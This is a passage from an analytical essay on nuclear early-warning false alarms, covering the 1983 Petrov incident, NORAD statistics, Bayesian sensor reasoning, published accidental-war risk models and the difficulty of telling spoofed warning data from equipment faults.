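The satellites sent their images to Serpukhov-15, a control centre south-west of Moscow, where computers classified each signal as a launch or not. Operators could also check images by eye, probably from smaller wide-angle telescopes on the same satellites, but these images were only an auxiliary source.

### The night of 26 September

Shortly after midnight a siren sounded and a red screen lit up with the word "launch". Petrov recalled in an interview for the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013) that the computer rated the alert's reliability as "highest". The computer then reported four more launches, one after another, and changed its message from "launch" to "missile strike".

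Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, but the people watching the satellite pictures could not see any missiles. Petrov telephoned the army's command centre and reported that the alarm was false. "I was only 50/50," he told the Associated Press in an interview that appeared in The Times of Israel's *32 years ago, this man saved the world* (2015). If he remembered correctly, he reported as fact something he thought only as likely as not. He told the BBC that he knew he had been right 23 minutes later, because a real attack would have arrived by then.

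Petrov seems to have been unable to keep the warning from his superiors, although many popular accounts say he withheld it. The BBC says this too, but the same article has him telephoning headquarters to report a malfunction. Podvig writes that the computer had already sent the alarm to the army's command centre, and it seems to have gone on automatically to the General Staff. If so, Petrov's contribution was to assess the warning. Forden and colleagues think the General Staff may even have been phoning him for more information.

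### Why the equipment check found nothing

A high-level commission investigated the alarm and reported to the defence minister. It reportedly found that Oko's software had processed the signal incorrectly in difficult lighting conditions. Podvig bases this on an account published in 1993 by General Yuri Votintsev, Petrov's commanding officer.

Forden and colleagues suggest that sunlight reflected off clouds may have caused the alarm. When the siren sounded, a line from Cosmos 1382, the satellite on watch, through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana would have pointed straight at the sun. High clouds over Malmstrom could then have reflected sunlight to the satellite, and the computer would have counted a new launch as each cloud lit up. The geometry follows from the satellite's orbit, but the clouds are a guess, as Forden and colleagues acknowledge.

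They point out that the next year the Soviet Union stationed a warning satellite over the eastern Atlantic, where it could see the missile fields from another angle. This is weaker support than it seems, because Podvig's history shows that the Soviet Union had registered that position in 1981, with operations due to begin in 1982. A satellite there would also have kept the system running when other satellites failed, which was a reason to station one regardless of what happened in September 1983.

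If the commission was right, the satellite had measured real light and the computer had run its program as written, but the program was wrong for that kind of light. The crew could not have found such an error by checking the equipment, because a check only establishes whether the parts are working as designed. It would have found no fault during a real attack either. If anything, the result should have worried Petrov more, because it made a broken component less likely and left fewer harmless explanations.

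The "highest" reliability rating was also weak evidence. Petrov told the BBC that a target had to pass 28 or 29 levels of checking before the computer confirmed it. Those levels probably all examined the same signal from the same satellite, so a reflection that looked enough like a missile could pass every one. Petrov was suspicious because the alert was so strong and clear. That would be a good reason for doubt if real launches usually failed a few checks, but he did not claim that they did.

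### How good were Petrov's reasons?

Only the missing confirmations were direct evidence of whether missiles were in the air. Petrov told the Associated Press that ground radar had not confirmed the launches and that he trusted radar more than the satellites. But Soviet radars could detect warheads only once they rose above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact, so even in a real attack they would have detected nothing for about the first half of an ICBM's flight. Petrov seems to have made his report during those early minutes, when the lack of radar tracks was very weak evidence of a false alarm.

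The satellite pictures were better evidence, because a burning missile might have been visible in them immediately. How much better depends on how often an operator would have spotted a real plume on that auxiliary channel, and Podvig gives no figure. Petrov was right to give the observers more weight than his instructions did. According to the BBC, those instructions told him to rely on the computer and treated the observers as a support service.

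Petrov's most famous reason for judging the alarm false was the small number of missiles. He had learned in training that an American attack would be massive, and PBS quotes him as saying that people "don't start it with only five missiles". This is a strong argument against a planned first strike but a much weaker one against an accidental or unauthorised launch, which might well involve a handful of missiles. The low count alone therefore could not establish what Petrov reported, which was that the system had malfunctioned.

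If Forden and colleagues are right, it was also luck that the system reported only five missiles, because the count depended on how many clouds happened to reflect sunlight. PBS raises the possibility that the same effect could have produced hundreds of false launches. In that case, Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm, that a real attack would involve many more missiles, would have been a reason to believe it.

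Petrov also thought a surprise attack unlikely. Soviet officers generally expected a nuclear war to grow out of a long crisis or a conventional war, and Podvig believes this helped them dismiss false alarms. But according to *A Cold War Conundrum* (Fischer, 1997), a monograph published by the CIA, Soviet intelligence services had been on alert since 1981 for signs that the United States was planning a surprise nuclear strike. Their collection programme was known as RYAN. Three and a half weeks before Petrov's alarm, Soviet fighters had shot down a South Korean airliner, killing all 269 people aboard. An officer who took the RYAN alert seriously could reasonably have judged the same alarm differently.

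Petrov's distrust of the new system was better founded. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2016) notes that false alarms are more common early in a warning system's life, and Oko's satellites had been failing for a decade. TIME reports that Petrov had helped to design and install the facility, so he probably knew its weaknesses better than most duty officers. But this kind of distrust applies to every alarm, true or false. It also fades as the system improves, so a later officer who had seen a better record would have had less reason to question a rare error.

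Together these reasons made a false alarm the better guess, but they did not make it safe to rule out a launch. Petrov deserves credit for acting on that guess under great pressure. He believed that his colleagues, all professional soldiers with no civilian education, would have accepted the alarm if one of them had been on shift.

### Did Petrov prevent a war?

In the standard account, Soviet leaders would probably have retaliated if Petrov had confirmed the warning. The BBC says Soviet protocol required a nuclear response. Podvig disagrees. There were at least three higher command centres between Petrov's centre and any decision, and alarms reached the General Staff fairly regularly. He has found no evidence that any of those centres was ready to treat this alarm as an attack, or that the General Staff was considering action. Because Soviet practice was to wait for nuclear explosions on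 Soviet territory before firing, he thinks the alarm could at most have led to a preliminary command, which would have made it possible to transmit a launch order.

Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired general and expert on Russia's strategic forces, also played down Petrov's decision. He told the Associated Press that the leadership would have waited for confirmation from radar. Podvig describes a different threshold, but under either one a satellite alarm alone would not have been enough.

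Podvig's argument is weak where it relies on the lack of any sign that the General Staff considered acting, because almost no documents are available. He has better evidence from other cases. The alarm of January 1978, for example, reached the General Staff as an apparent attack, and officers above the radar site in the chain of command cancelled it. His argument is also stronger because Soviet radars should have been tracking warheads within about 15 minutes if the attack was real, and in a false alarm they would have found none.

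Podvig's emphasis has changed since 2000, when he, Forden and Postol called the episode an "unexpected and all but disastrous incident". By 2025 he thought its danger "somewhat exaggerated", and he told Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, "Nobody would've pressed the button". He still praised Petrov's "courage and guts" in contradicting a computerised system that the Soviet military was very proud of.

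Podvig is probably right that officers higher up would have recognised the alarm as false, but nobody can say with confidence how they would have behaved in the meantime if Petrov had told them it was real. The Soviet military gave Petrov little thanks and reprimanded him for mistakes in his logbook. He believed that the investigators had wanted to blame him for the flaws of a system that had been rushed into service.

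### Alarms in tense times and calm ones

Six weeks later, from 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer 83, an exercise that simulated the move from conventional to nuclear war. How much it alarmed Moscow is still disputed. RAND calls it a "one-sided crisis", meaning that only one side saw it as a crisis. Soviet documents that the National Security Archive published in 2018 indicate that senior figures in the intelligence services, the military and the Politburo feared, "to varying degrees", a Western first strike under cover of an exercise. Those who feared such an attack at some point in 1983 did not necessarily believe during those five days that one had begun. *A Cold War Conundrum* describes the superpower confrontation of the period as "essentially a war of words".

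Suppose Oko had reported five launches during the NATO exercise. The cause would have had to be some other error, because the reflection that Forden and colleagues describe depended on the sun's position near the equinox. A clean equipment check and an empty satellite picture would have been the same evidence as in September. But Petrov could not have dismissed a surprise attack so easily while NATO was rehearsing nuclear war. He had been at even odds in September, so with that reason weakened, he might have reported a real attack. Tension doesn't always push people toward believing an alarm, though. Podvig sees some evidence that the risk of escalation over Ukraine has made governments more cautious in judging what they see.

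A false alarm can reach a country's leader even when political relations are relaxed. Relations between Russia and the West were good in January 1995, when Russian radars picked up the research rocket from Norway. Postol (2015) writes that the military still called President Boris Yeltsin and kept him informed while it tracked the rocket. Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear communications terminal. Podvig doubts this, because no disinterested source has confirmed it and there is some evidence that somebody showed him the terminal a day later. Opinions of the danger also differ. Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* quotes the journalist David Hoffman, who thought these might have been among the most dangerous moments of the nuclear age, and Dvorkin, who saw no danger, "none at all".

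There is more agreement about what went wrong. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. The rocket was also much larger than any launched from that site before, so experience with earlier launches was of little help. Norway later changed its notification procedure.

Russia detected another Norwegian research rocket in January 1999. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Norwegian Missile Launch a "Routine" Event This Time* (1999), Norway had again given notice, and a Russian military spokesman calmly announced that the rocket had posed no threat. By then, Russia had about three satellites in the long, narrow orbits, down from eight or nine, and the loss of a radar in Latvia had opened a gap over the North Atlantic. The operators coped better despite this decline in their equipment, most likely because this time they knew that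 a rocket was coming.

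## How much do agreeing or disagreeing sensors prove?

A radar track like those of the Norwegian rockets cannot show by itself whether an attack has begun. Officers also have to consider how likely an attack was before the track appeared.

Bayes' rule, a basic theorem of probability, shows how to combine the two. It is easiest to use with odds:

odds of attack after the warning = odds of attack before the warning × likelihood ratio

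The prior probability is how likely an attack was before the warning arrived, and it sets the starting odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of getting this warning during an attack divided by the probability of getting it when there is no attack. A warning with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 multiplies the odds of an attack by 1,000. If the odds started at one to a million, they are now one to a thousand, and the warning is still almost certainly false. Statisticians call this the base-rate problem, in which even a good detector produces mostly false alarms because the event it detects is very rare.

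### Nearly a thousand conferences

Hart and Goldwater counted 147 display conferences about possible threats, 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980. There were also 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and 2,159 in the first half of 1980. Over those eighteen months, officers held only four threat assessment conferences and no missile attack conference.

*The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War* (Marsh, 1985), a US Navy lieutenant's master's thesis, gives a longer series of figures that NORAD supplied.

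| Year | Routine display conferences | Display conferences for possible threats | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 1,567 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 1,009 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 3,815 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 2,851 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 3,716 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 3,294 | 255 | 0 |

Over seven years, officers called 999 conferences about possible threats, and none of those threats was an attack. Even if each conference had carried a 0.3 per cent chance of being about a real attack, there would have been about a one in twenty chance of seeing none in 999. The belief that the true chance was far lower is based more on politics and deterrence than on the count.

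The number of possible threats rose almost sixfold, while threat assessment conferences stopped after 1980. Marsh explains the rise by more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria from the Joint Chiefs of Staff for calling a conference. Procedures for threat assessment conferences had changed too. If a sensor site could not confirm a launch, NORAD's commander would now probably look for a fault before calling one. Both trends therefore partly reflect the thresholds officials had set, and neither accurately measures how often the equipment malfunctioned.

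No comparable figures are public for recent years. Hayes cites a typical load of six to 20 missiles in a quiet shift at the Buckley ground station, and notes that combatants in recent wars may fire hundreds in a day.

### One sensor, then two

A worked example shows how much a second sensor can add. The numbers are illustrative, since the real ones are secret or unknown:

- P(A), the prior probability that an attack begins in a given half-hour, is one in a million (10⁻⁶).
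- d, the probability that a sensor reports an attack that is under way, is 0.95.
- f, the probability that a sensor reports an attack in a half-hour without one, through some error of its own, is one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴).

A year has about 17,500 half-hours, so f amounts to nearly two false reports a year from each sensor. That is close to the two or three a year that NORAD's spokesmen attributed to computers and communications equipment. P(A) amounts to an attack about every 57 years, which is probably too high a rate for a calm period. A lower P(A) would make every warning below less credible.

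When one sensor reports an attack, the odds are P(A) × d / f, or 0.0095. The probability of attack is about 1 per cent. The warning has multiplied the odds by 9,500 and is still false about 99 times in 100. (Strictly, the prior odds are P(A) divided by the probability of no attack, but that is so close to 1 that it makes no difference.)

Now suppose that two sensors report an attack in the same half-hour. If the attack is real, both must have detected it, which has a probability of d₁ × d₂. If there is no attack, they could still agree for three reasons. Two unrelated errors could coincide, with a probability of f₁ × f₂. A common-cause failure, meaning one fault that corrupts several channels that people had assumed to be independent, could affect both, with probability c. Or a deception could reach both, with probability s. These chances are small enough to add together, so:

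odds of attack = P(A) × d₁ × d₂ / (f₁ × f₂ + c + s)

| Ways for both sensors to be wrong | c | s | Odds of attack | Probability of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coincidence only | 0 | 0 | 90 to 1 | 99% |
| Coincidence or common cause | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | 1 to 11 | 8% |
| Coincidence or deception | 0 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 to 10 | 47% |
| All three | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ | 1 to 12 | 8% |

If sensors fail independently, their agreement is close to proof, with a 99 per cent probability that the attack is real. A common-cause failure that happens about once in six years, a tenth as often as one sensor's own errors, lowers that probability to 8 per cent. Making each sensor ten times less prone to its own errors would leave the probability at 8 per cent, because the shared fault causes almost all the false agreements.

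The value of c depends on which display an officer is looking at. In November 1979 and June 1980, NORAD's equipment sent out what looked like the combined findings of several sensors. These were two separate faults in the seven years Marsh's table covers, or one every three and a half years, which is a higher rate than the example assumes. Neither fault affected the data that some command posts received directly from the sensors. An officer who compared direct satellite and radar feeds had two nearly independent sources, whereas an officer who saw only NORAD's summary had one. A trained model that processed both sensors' data could remove this independence, as NORAD's summary did.

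The deception term is harder to estimate because a deceiver who could reach both channels, or the point where they join, would choose when to act. An average over calm and tense years may therefore be much too low for the risk at that time.

Any estimate of how often sensors agree without an attack should also include harmless launches, because satellites and radars that work perfectly will agree about a test missile or a research rocket. This agreement between different kinds of sensor, called dual phenomenology, is good evidence that a rocket is in the air. Officers still have to judge whether it is part of an attack from the number of rockets, their course and any advance notice, as they did with the Soviet training launch of March 1980.

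### When the second sensor is silent

If one sensor reports an attack and the other reports nothing, the odds are:

odds of attack = P(A) × d₁ × (1 − d₂) / (f₁ × (1 − f₂))

With the same numbers, if a working sensor stays silent, the odds of a real attack fall by a factor of about 20, to about 1 to 2,100, because the sensor would miss a real attack only 5 per cent of the time.

That is only true once the second sensor has had time to detect an attack. In Marsh's timings, a radar confirms an ICBM launch between five and a half and nine and a half minutes after it happens. Before then, d₂ is zero or close to it, so the radar's silence should not change the odds.

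An attacker might also have silenced the second sensor in a way the officer cannot detect. Suppose the chance of this is 50 per cent. During an attack, the sensor would then be silent 52.5 per cent of the time (50 per cent from interference, plus ordinary misses in 5 per cent of the remaining cases). Its silence now only about halves the odds of an attack, to roughly 1 to 200, which is about ten times higher than if interference were ruled out.

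The calculation changes again if the officer can see that the sensor has gone dead. Bruce Blair wrote that NORAD worried about saboteurs and, in a nuclear crisis, would have treated an inexplicable outage as a positive sign of attack. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) cites this account and notes that outages happened at about the same rate as conferences for possible threats. The chance of an outage in any given half-hour was therefore very roughly 1 in 100. If an attacker had a 50 per cent chance of knocking the sensor out, an outage would be 50 times as likely in an attack as in peace. Together with a report from the first sensor, it would raise the probability of attack from 1 per cent to about 32 per cent.

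So NORAD's rule had some logic, but it depended on outages and false reports being unrelated. A computer fault that produces false missile reports may well cut off a sensor feed too. If one false report in five came with an outage for this reason, the probability of attack would be only about 2 per cent.

### The same warning in a crisis

The same sensor report is more believable when an attack is already more likely. If a crisis raises the prior probability of attack to one in 10,000 per half-hour, which adds up to about 6 per cent over 13 days (the usual length given for the Cuban missile crisis), a report from one sensor that meant a 1 per cent chance of attack in calm times would mean a 49 per cent chance. Podvig (2025) writes that a crisis could make false alarms much more dangerous.

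NORAD took account of this in a crude way. According to Blair, it gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Barrett and colleagues compare the intelligence to a Bayesian prior. But with the numbers above, a crisis multiplies the odds by only about 100, while a sensor report multiplies them by 9,500. Starting from the calm prior, two independent sensors give a 99 per cent probability of attack, and one sensor with worrying intelligence gives 49 per cent. Under NORAD's rule, both combinations would have counted as high confidence. An intelligence warning can also stay in force for weeks, during which a single false alarm from one type of sensor would have been enough for a high-confidence assessment.

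Petrov's memory of being "50/50" looks odd as a probability estimate, and he may simply have meant that he didn't know. With the example's error rate, a single satellite warning leads to even odds only if the prior probability of attack was about one in 9,500 per half-hour, equivalent to one attack every six or seven months. Oko was new and probably less reliable than the example assumes, so the prior would have had to be even higher.

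### Where to set the threshold

Warning officers can miss a real attack or believe in one that isn't there. Marsh writes that making either mistake less likely makes the other more likely.

With a given set of sensors, a rule that reduces false alarms also misses more attacks. In the example, officers who acted on a report from either sensor would miss 1 attack in 400 but face three or four false alarms a year. If they waited for both sensors to agree, coincidental false alarms would come once in about 5,700 years, but they would miss nearly 1 attack in 10. Adding equipment can reduce both mistakes. With a third independent sensor and a rule that any two must agree, officers would miss fewer than 1 attack in 100, and coincidental false alarms would still be extremely rare. These figures leave out common-cause failures. Including them at the rate used earlier cuts the time between false agreements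 of two sensors from about 5,700 years to less than six.

The right threshold also depends on what officers will do once a warning crosses it. As a rule, a step is worth taking when the odds of attack are higher than the harm of taking it needlessly divided by the harm of failing to take it in a real attack. Starting bomber engines does little harm and is easy to reverse. If losing the bombers would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless engine start, odds of 1 to 1,000 are enough, and a warning from a single sensor easily meets that threshold. Hart and Goldwater also called the engine starts of June 1980 prudent, though without this calculation.

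Missiles, by contrast, cannot be recalled, and a mistaken launch would start a nuclear war that might otherwise never have happened. A correct launch would save part of the missile force but not the cities already under attack. Odds of 90 to 1 in favor of an attack still leave about a 1 in 90 chance that there is none, and those odds depended on ruling out any common cause.

### Three attempts to estimate the risk

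Marsh and two later groups of researchers used the conference figures to estimate how likely a false alarm was to end in nuclear war.

In Marsh's timeline, a president would have between 14 and 21 minutes to decide after satellites and radars had confirmed an ICBM attack and the commanders had conferred. For a submarine-launched missile, the president would have three minutes at most, and possibly none. Marsh compared launch-on-warning, in which the United States would fire some of its ICBMs on the evidence of one type of sensor, with launch-under-attack, in which it would wait for dual phenomenology, meaning evidence from two types of sensor. Marsh describes launch-under-attack as American policy at the time.

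For launch-on-warning, Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences in six years, or one false alarm a year (the table covers seven years, so the rate is slightly lower). If the president launched in response, the average wait for an accidental war would be about a year. Marsh treats this as a minimum, because a false alarm would have to last long enough to persuade the president.

To trigger a launch under attack, two false alarms would have to overlap for at least the three minutes it takes to launch. Since an ICBM's flight takes 30 minutes, the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of this is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 0.00005. The expected wait is therefore 19,467 years. For submarine-launched missiles, the second alarm must begin within nine minutes, and the expected wait is 58,400 years. Marsh thought the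 real waits would be even longer, because the two alarms would also have to come from different types of sensor and agree on where the missiles were launched and where they would land.

The long waits depend almost entirely on the assumption that false alarms are independent. Marsh left sabotage and human error out of the model, while acknowledging that sabotage would shorten the wait. If just one false alarm in 100 looked like agreement between satellites and radars, the expected wait would fall from 19,467 years to about 100. Marsh's data include the simulated raid of 1979 and the failed chip of 1980, which both produced false evidence of this kind on some displays. Marsh also writes that the sensor sites had no indication of a launch in any of the six cases. That cannot be right for October 1979, when the Mt. Hebo radar reported the missile, or for March 1980, when the missiles were real.

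Marsh criticised earlier work by Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, who counted every conference for a possible threat as a false alarm. Their definition gives 255 false alarms for 1983, while Marsh's gives none. They also assumed that retaliation would follow automatically if an alarm took too long to resolve, and Marsh thought they had ignored the people in the system.

In *Accidental Nuclear War* (1986), Wallace, Crissey and Sennott modelled the warning and launch sequence and found that leaders would have almost no time to decide unless they adopted launch-on-warning. They saw evidence that both superpowers expected to be forced into that policy in a serious crisis. Using NORAD's data, they concluded that a lengthy crisis would produce a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack about 50 per cent of the time.

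The length of an alarm matters most in this kind of model. Barrett and colleagues, who adapted it, assume that the time officers need to resolve an alarm follows an exponential distribution, so most alarms end quickly and a few last much longer. If the average is y minutes and leaders have w minutes to decide, the chance that an alarm is still unresolved at the deadline is e^(−w/y). As a rough calculation, a 30-day crisis would bring about 21 alarms at the 1983 rate. If officers took three and a half minutes on average to resolve each one and leaders had 12 minutes to decide, the chance of at least one unresolved alarm would be 50 per cent. It would be 7 per cent if leaders had 20 minutes, and 98 per cent if they had six.

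Nobody has published data showing that alarms follow this distribution. Barrett and colleagues say the assumption came mainly from mathematical reasoning. They describe an unresolved alarm as a situation in which a leader might face great pressure to launch, which is not the same as a war. They also point out that Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how often crises occur.

Barrett and colleagues tried to fill these gaps for the United States and Russia. They drew a fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that could cause it. In their tree, a mistaken launch requires a serious false alarm, a decision to bring it to the country's leader, and the leader's order to fire. The false alarm could be one of the usual kind or, much more rarely, a terrorist nuclear attack that looked like a strike by the other country. During a crisis, an unresolved alarm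 from one type of sensor could be enough.

They took the rates of the usual false alarms from the seven years in Marsh's table. For the annual chance of a crisis, they used a range from zero to 6 per cent, with 2 per cent the most likely value, equivalent to one Cuban missile crisis in 50 years. They then ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain number from its range. In the June 2013 preprint, the median chance of a mistaken launch by either country was 0.9 per cent a year and the mean was 2 per cent. The middle 90 per cent of results ran from 0.02 to 7 per cent. If leaders would never believe a warning in calm times, the median fell to 0.3 per cent and the mean to 1 per cent.

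### Can anyone estimate an event that has never happened?

The weakest number in the Barrett model is the chance that a leader would launch. No leader has launched on a false alarm, so the researchers used a standard formula for events with no recorded cases. They counted one relevant trial in calm periods, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, which gives an average chance of one in three, and none in crises, which gives one in two. These averages come almost entirely from the starting assumption that every probability is equally likely. The single trial is also in dispute, because Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used his nuclear terminal in 1995.

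Under the same method, halving the number of false alarms does not halve the estimated risk. Fewer false alarms mean fewer recorded cases in which officers kept an alarm from reaching the president, and with fewer such successes the formula assigns each remaining alarm a higher chance of failure. This is a result of the statistics, not evidence that better equipment would help less than expected.

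Past experience is a weak check on any of these results. Barrett and colleagues calculate that, at the 95 per cent confidence level, 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war rule out only an annual risk above about 8 per cent. They also acknowledge that their false-alarm figures were three decades old, that they had to assume Russian procedures resembled American ones, and that their estimate of how often crises occur may be too high.

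Barrett and colleagues find some reassurance in an estimate by Martin Hellman, who put the risk of nuclear war from all causes at about 1 per cent a year. Lundgren (2018), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes' theorem to put the expected probability of nuclear war over 66 years at more than 50 per cent, or a little over 1 per cent a year. But both estimates include wars that begin in other ways, so they should be higher than an estimate for false alarms alone. Barrett and colleagues also borrowed Hellman's figures for crises, along with Marsh's conference counts and the decision times of Wallace and colleagues. Agreement between models that share inputs has the same weakness as agreement between sensors that share a computer.

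*Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk* asks how much confidence any estimate of this kind deserves, and notes that even a very low annual risk leads to near certainty over enough years if it does not decrease. The number of years is very uncertain. At the low end of Barrett and colleagues' range, the chance of a mistaken launch reaches 50 per cent after about 3,500 years, and at the high end after about ten. RAND found that the United States appeared to have no consistently used method for assessing the risk.

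Comparisons within one model are more useful, because some of the model's errors affect both estimates in similar ways. Barrett and colleagues modelled what would happen if both countries credibly kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, giving leaders more time to resolve a warning. The median risk fell from 0.9 to 0.3 per cent a year. If leaders are only a tenth as likely to launch as the model assumes, both figures are too high by roughly the same factor, and the submarine measure still removes about two-thirds of the risk.

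## Can deliberate deception be told from a fault?

The false alarms that officers dismissed in 1979, 1980 and 1983 had accidental causes. Simulated missiles reached live displays, a chip failed, and sunlight probably reflected off clouds into a satellite. Spoofing would be harder to recognise, because a deceiver can find out what officers look for, much of which is public, and supply it. The deceiver might want officers to believe in an attack that isn't happening or dismiss a real one, and a test that works well against one aim may work badly against the other.

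### The operators' tests against an informed deceiver

| Test | Could someone faking an attack pass it? | Could someone hiding an attack exploit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Have the sensors detected anything? | Only by reaching the sensors, or every sensor feed that officers can check | Yes, by keeping the feeds quiet while they still appear to work |
| Do the numbers follow a logical pattern? | Easily | Easily, by adding nonsense to real data |
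| Do the command posts' displays agree? | Yes, by acting before the data go out to the separate posts | Yes, by altering one display |
| Are there enough missiles for a real attack? | Easily, by showing more | Only by also falsifying what the sensors count |
| Is there a political crisis? | Yes, by waiting for one | Yes, by choosing a calm period |

The check on the sensors is the strongest of the five. The exercise data in NORAD's computers failed it within about a minute in November 1979, and forged data in the same place would have failed just as quickly. To pass, a deceiver would have to fake satellite detections and then, several minutes later, radar tracks on matching paths, in two different kinds of equipment. Faking the start of an attack is easier, because only the satellites should detect an ICBM in its first few minutes. The check also depends on who can see which sensors. In 1980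 the northern radars reported only to NORAD, so anyone able to falsify NORAD's output could have falsified all the information the other command posts had about those radars.

An illogical pattern in warning data is good evidence of a broken part. But a deceiver could presumably produce data as convincing as the exercise data that showed a false raid in November 1979, so a logical pattern is poor evidence of an attack. Comparing displays also helps little, since that false raid appeared on all the main displays, and displays can differ even when they are working.

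A deceiver can also choose how many missiles to fake and wait for a crisis, which would remove two of Petrov's reasons for doubt. The same forgery would be far more convincing during a crisis, because officers would already think an attack more likely. A third country or a terrorist group that wanted two rivals to fight would not have to cause the crisis itself.

### Making a real attack look like a fault

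To fake an attack, a deceiver has to fool every independent source that officers can consult, but a single convincing sign of malfunction may be enough to make them dismiss a real one. In June 1980, officers treated erratic counts and mismatched displays as reasons to disbelieve the warning. An attacker who added stray numbers to genuine warning data would give officers the same reasons, without needing to know what a real attack looks like on the screen. The sensors would still be detecting missiles, so officers who checked the direct feeds should see them, but they would have to do this while dealing with an apparent malfunction.

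Frank Nuño, a naval officer, and Vaughn Standley, who managed research on detecting nuclear explosions from space, worry more about this than about false alarms. *Bolt Out of the Blue*, their 2018 article in War on the Rocks, begins with the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. Two American radar operators picked up more than 50 aircraft 137 miles away. One of them tested the equipment, found no fault and reported the contact, but was told that the aircraft were friendly bombers. The Japanese attack began within minutes. Petrov's crew also found no fault in their equipment, but their alarm was false.

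Nuño and Standley think an enemy could encourage the same mistake. In their example, disinformation might persuade officers that a nuclear explosion high above the earth was a meteorite. They also expect officers to hesitate if they have been "burned by false alarms unknowingly contrived by the enemy".

The worked example in the previous section assumed just under two false reports a year from each sensor. If an enemy contrived another sixteen a year from one sensor, its false reports would be about ten times as common, and any later report from that sensor would raise the odds of attack only a tenth as much. Officers who discounted that report would be reasoning correctly from their own records. The enemy would take a risk, though, because each contrived alarm might provoke a response or leave evidence of tampering.

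Nuño and Standley also criticise software that reports a nuclear explosion only when several sensors agree, because it makes a detection less likely. Insiders call this "the silent sensor syndrome". Deception makes the problem worse, because if two sensors must agree and an attacker can silence one of them, the system misses every attack.

The article's main remedy is training in which a "red team" stages disinformation, cyber attacks and a simulated surprise strike, and gives operators little time to react. This would probably help officers cope with confusion. But training that makes officers more willing to believe in a surprise attack also makes them more willing to believe in a forged one, and the article has little on that danger. Staff would also have to keep the simulated strikes off live displays, which they failed to do in November 1979.

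### Has anyone spoofed a nuclear warning?

There seems to be no publicly documented case of spoofed nuclear warning data. Published accounts of the false alarms described so far do not attribute them to deception, and Nuño and Standley rely on Pearl Harbor and hypothetical attacks. But governments would probably keep such a case secret, and investigators do not always find a cause. The cause of the Mt. Hebo radar's false alarm in October 1979, for example, is still uncertain. Nothing suggests that anyone spoofed that radar, though the public record can't rule it out.

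*A One-Class Explainable AI Framework* (Dahm, Theos and colleagues, 2025) reports that the nuclear industry has already recorded attacks that resemble data falsification. The best known is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant while reportedly replaying recordings of normal readings. The equivalent in missile warning would be a screen that shows no missiles during an attack.

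Writers on nuclear policy have no public case of such deception to study, so they have mostly reasoned about possibilities. In *Hacking the Bomb* (2018), the British scholar Andrew Futter distinguishes between cyber operations meant to cause a nuclear launch and those meant to stop nuclear forces from working. He expects terrorists and other third parties to be more interested in causing a launch, and states in disabling an opponent. If he is right, a state that fears another state should worry most about a hidden attack. None of the false alarms of 1978 to 1983 is an example of one.

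Erik Gartzke and Jon Lindsay argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (2017) that secrecy makes cyber operations against nuclear command systems especially dangerous in a crisis. A state deters its opponent by making its strength known. But if it has compromised the opponent's nuclear command system, it can't reveal this, because the opponent would repair the weakness. The opponent stays overconfident, the attacker knows it has an advantage, and both have less reason to back down.

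James Acton is more concerned with misinterpretation. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), he points out that warning satellites and command networks serve both conventional and nuclear operations, so an attack on them for conventional reasons could look like preparation for a nuclear strike. He has also argued that a state that finds an intruder in its network may be unable to tell whether the intruder came to spy or to corrupt data. Proof of tampering would therefore not establish its purpose. An officer who learned that somebody had interfered with a warning system might reasonably think an attack more likely, even if none was coming.

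### Why a fault and a forgery can look the same

Engineers who protect power grids, reactors and aircraft face a similar problem, and they can run experiments on it. They often start from the residual, which is the difference between what a sensor reports and what a model of the system predicts:

r(k) = y(k) − ŷ(k)

Here y(k) is the reading at time step k, and ŷ(k) is the prediction. To make the prediction, the model uses the commands that a controller has sent to the machine, and it corrects itself a little after each new reading. A detector then compares the squared residual with its normal variance, σ²:

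J(k) = r(k)² / σ²

It sounds an alarm when J is above a threshold. (With several sensors, a matrix takes the place of σ².)

Suppose a control station heats a distant tank over a network. The model predicts a temperature of 52 degrees, but the reading is 55, so the residual is 3 degrees. If residuals normally have a standard deviation of 1 degree, J is 9. This exceeds a threshold of 6.6, which would give about one false alarm in 100 readings, so the detector raises an alarm. The station would receive the same reading if the heater had stuck on too high a setting, if the thermometer read 3 degrees too high, or if someone had changed 52 to 55 on the network.

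Li, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems*, derive this as a general result for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes. In simplified form:

residual at the station = effect of faults and noise − effect of the attack

The station can calculate only the residual on the left-hand side, and many combinations on the right would give the same result. Li and colleagues conclude that this residual alone cannot separate faults from attacks.

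An attacker with a good model of the machine can exploit this by changing the commands and adjusting the readings to match, so that the residual stays near zero while the damage is done. Replaying old readings from a period of steady operation has much the same effect. The attacker can also leave the machine alone and falsify the data so that the station's fault detector keeps sounding. Li and colleagues warn that this could flood operators with false alarms and think research on secure control has overlooked this kind of attack. It closely resembles the contrived alarms that Nuño and Standley describe.

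### A detector at each end of the link

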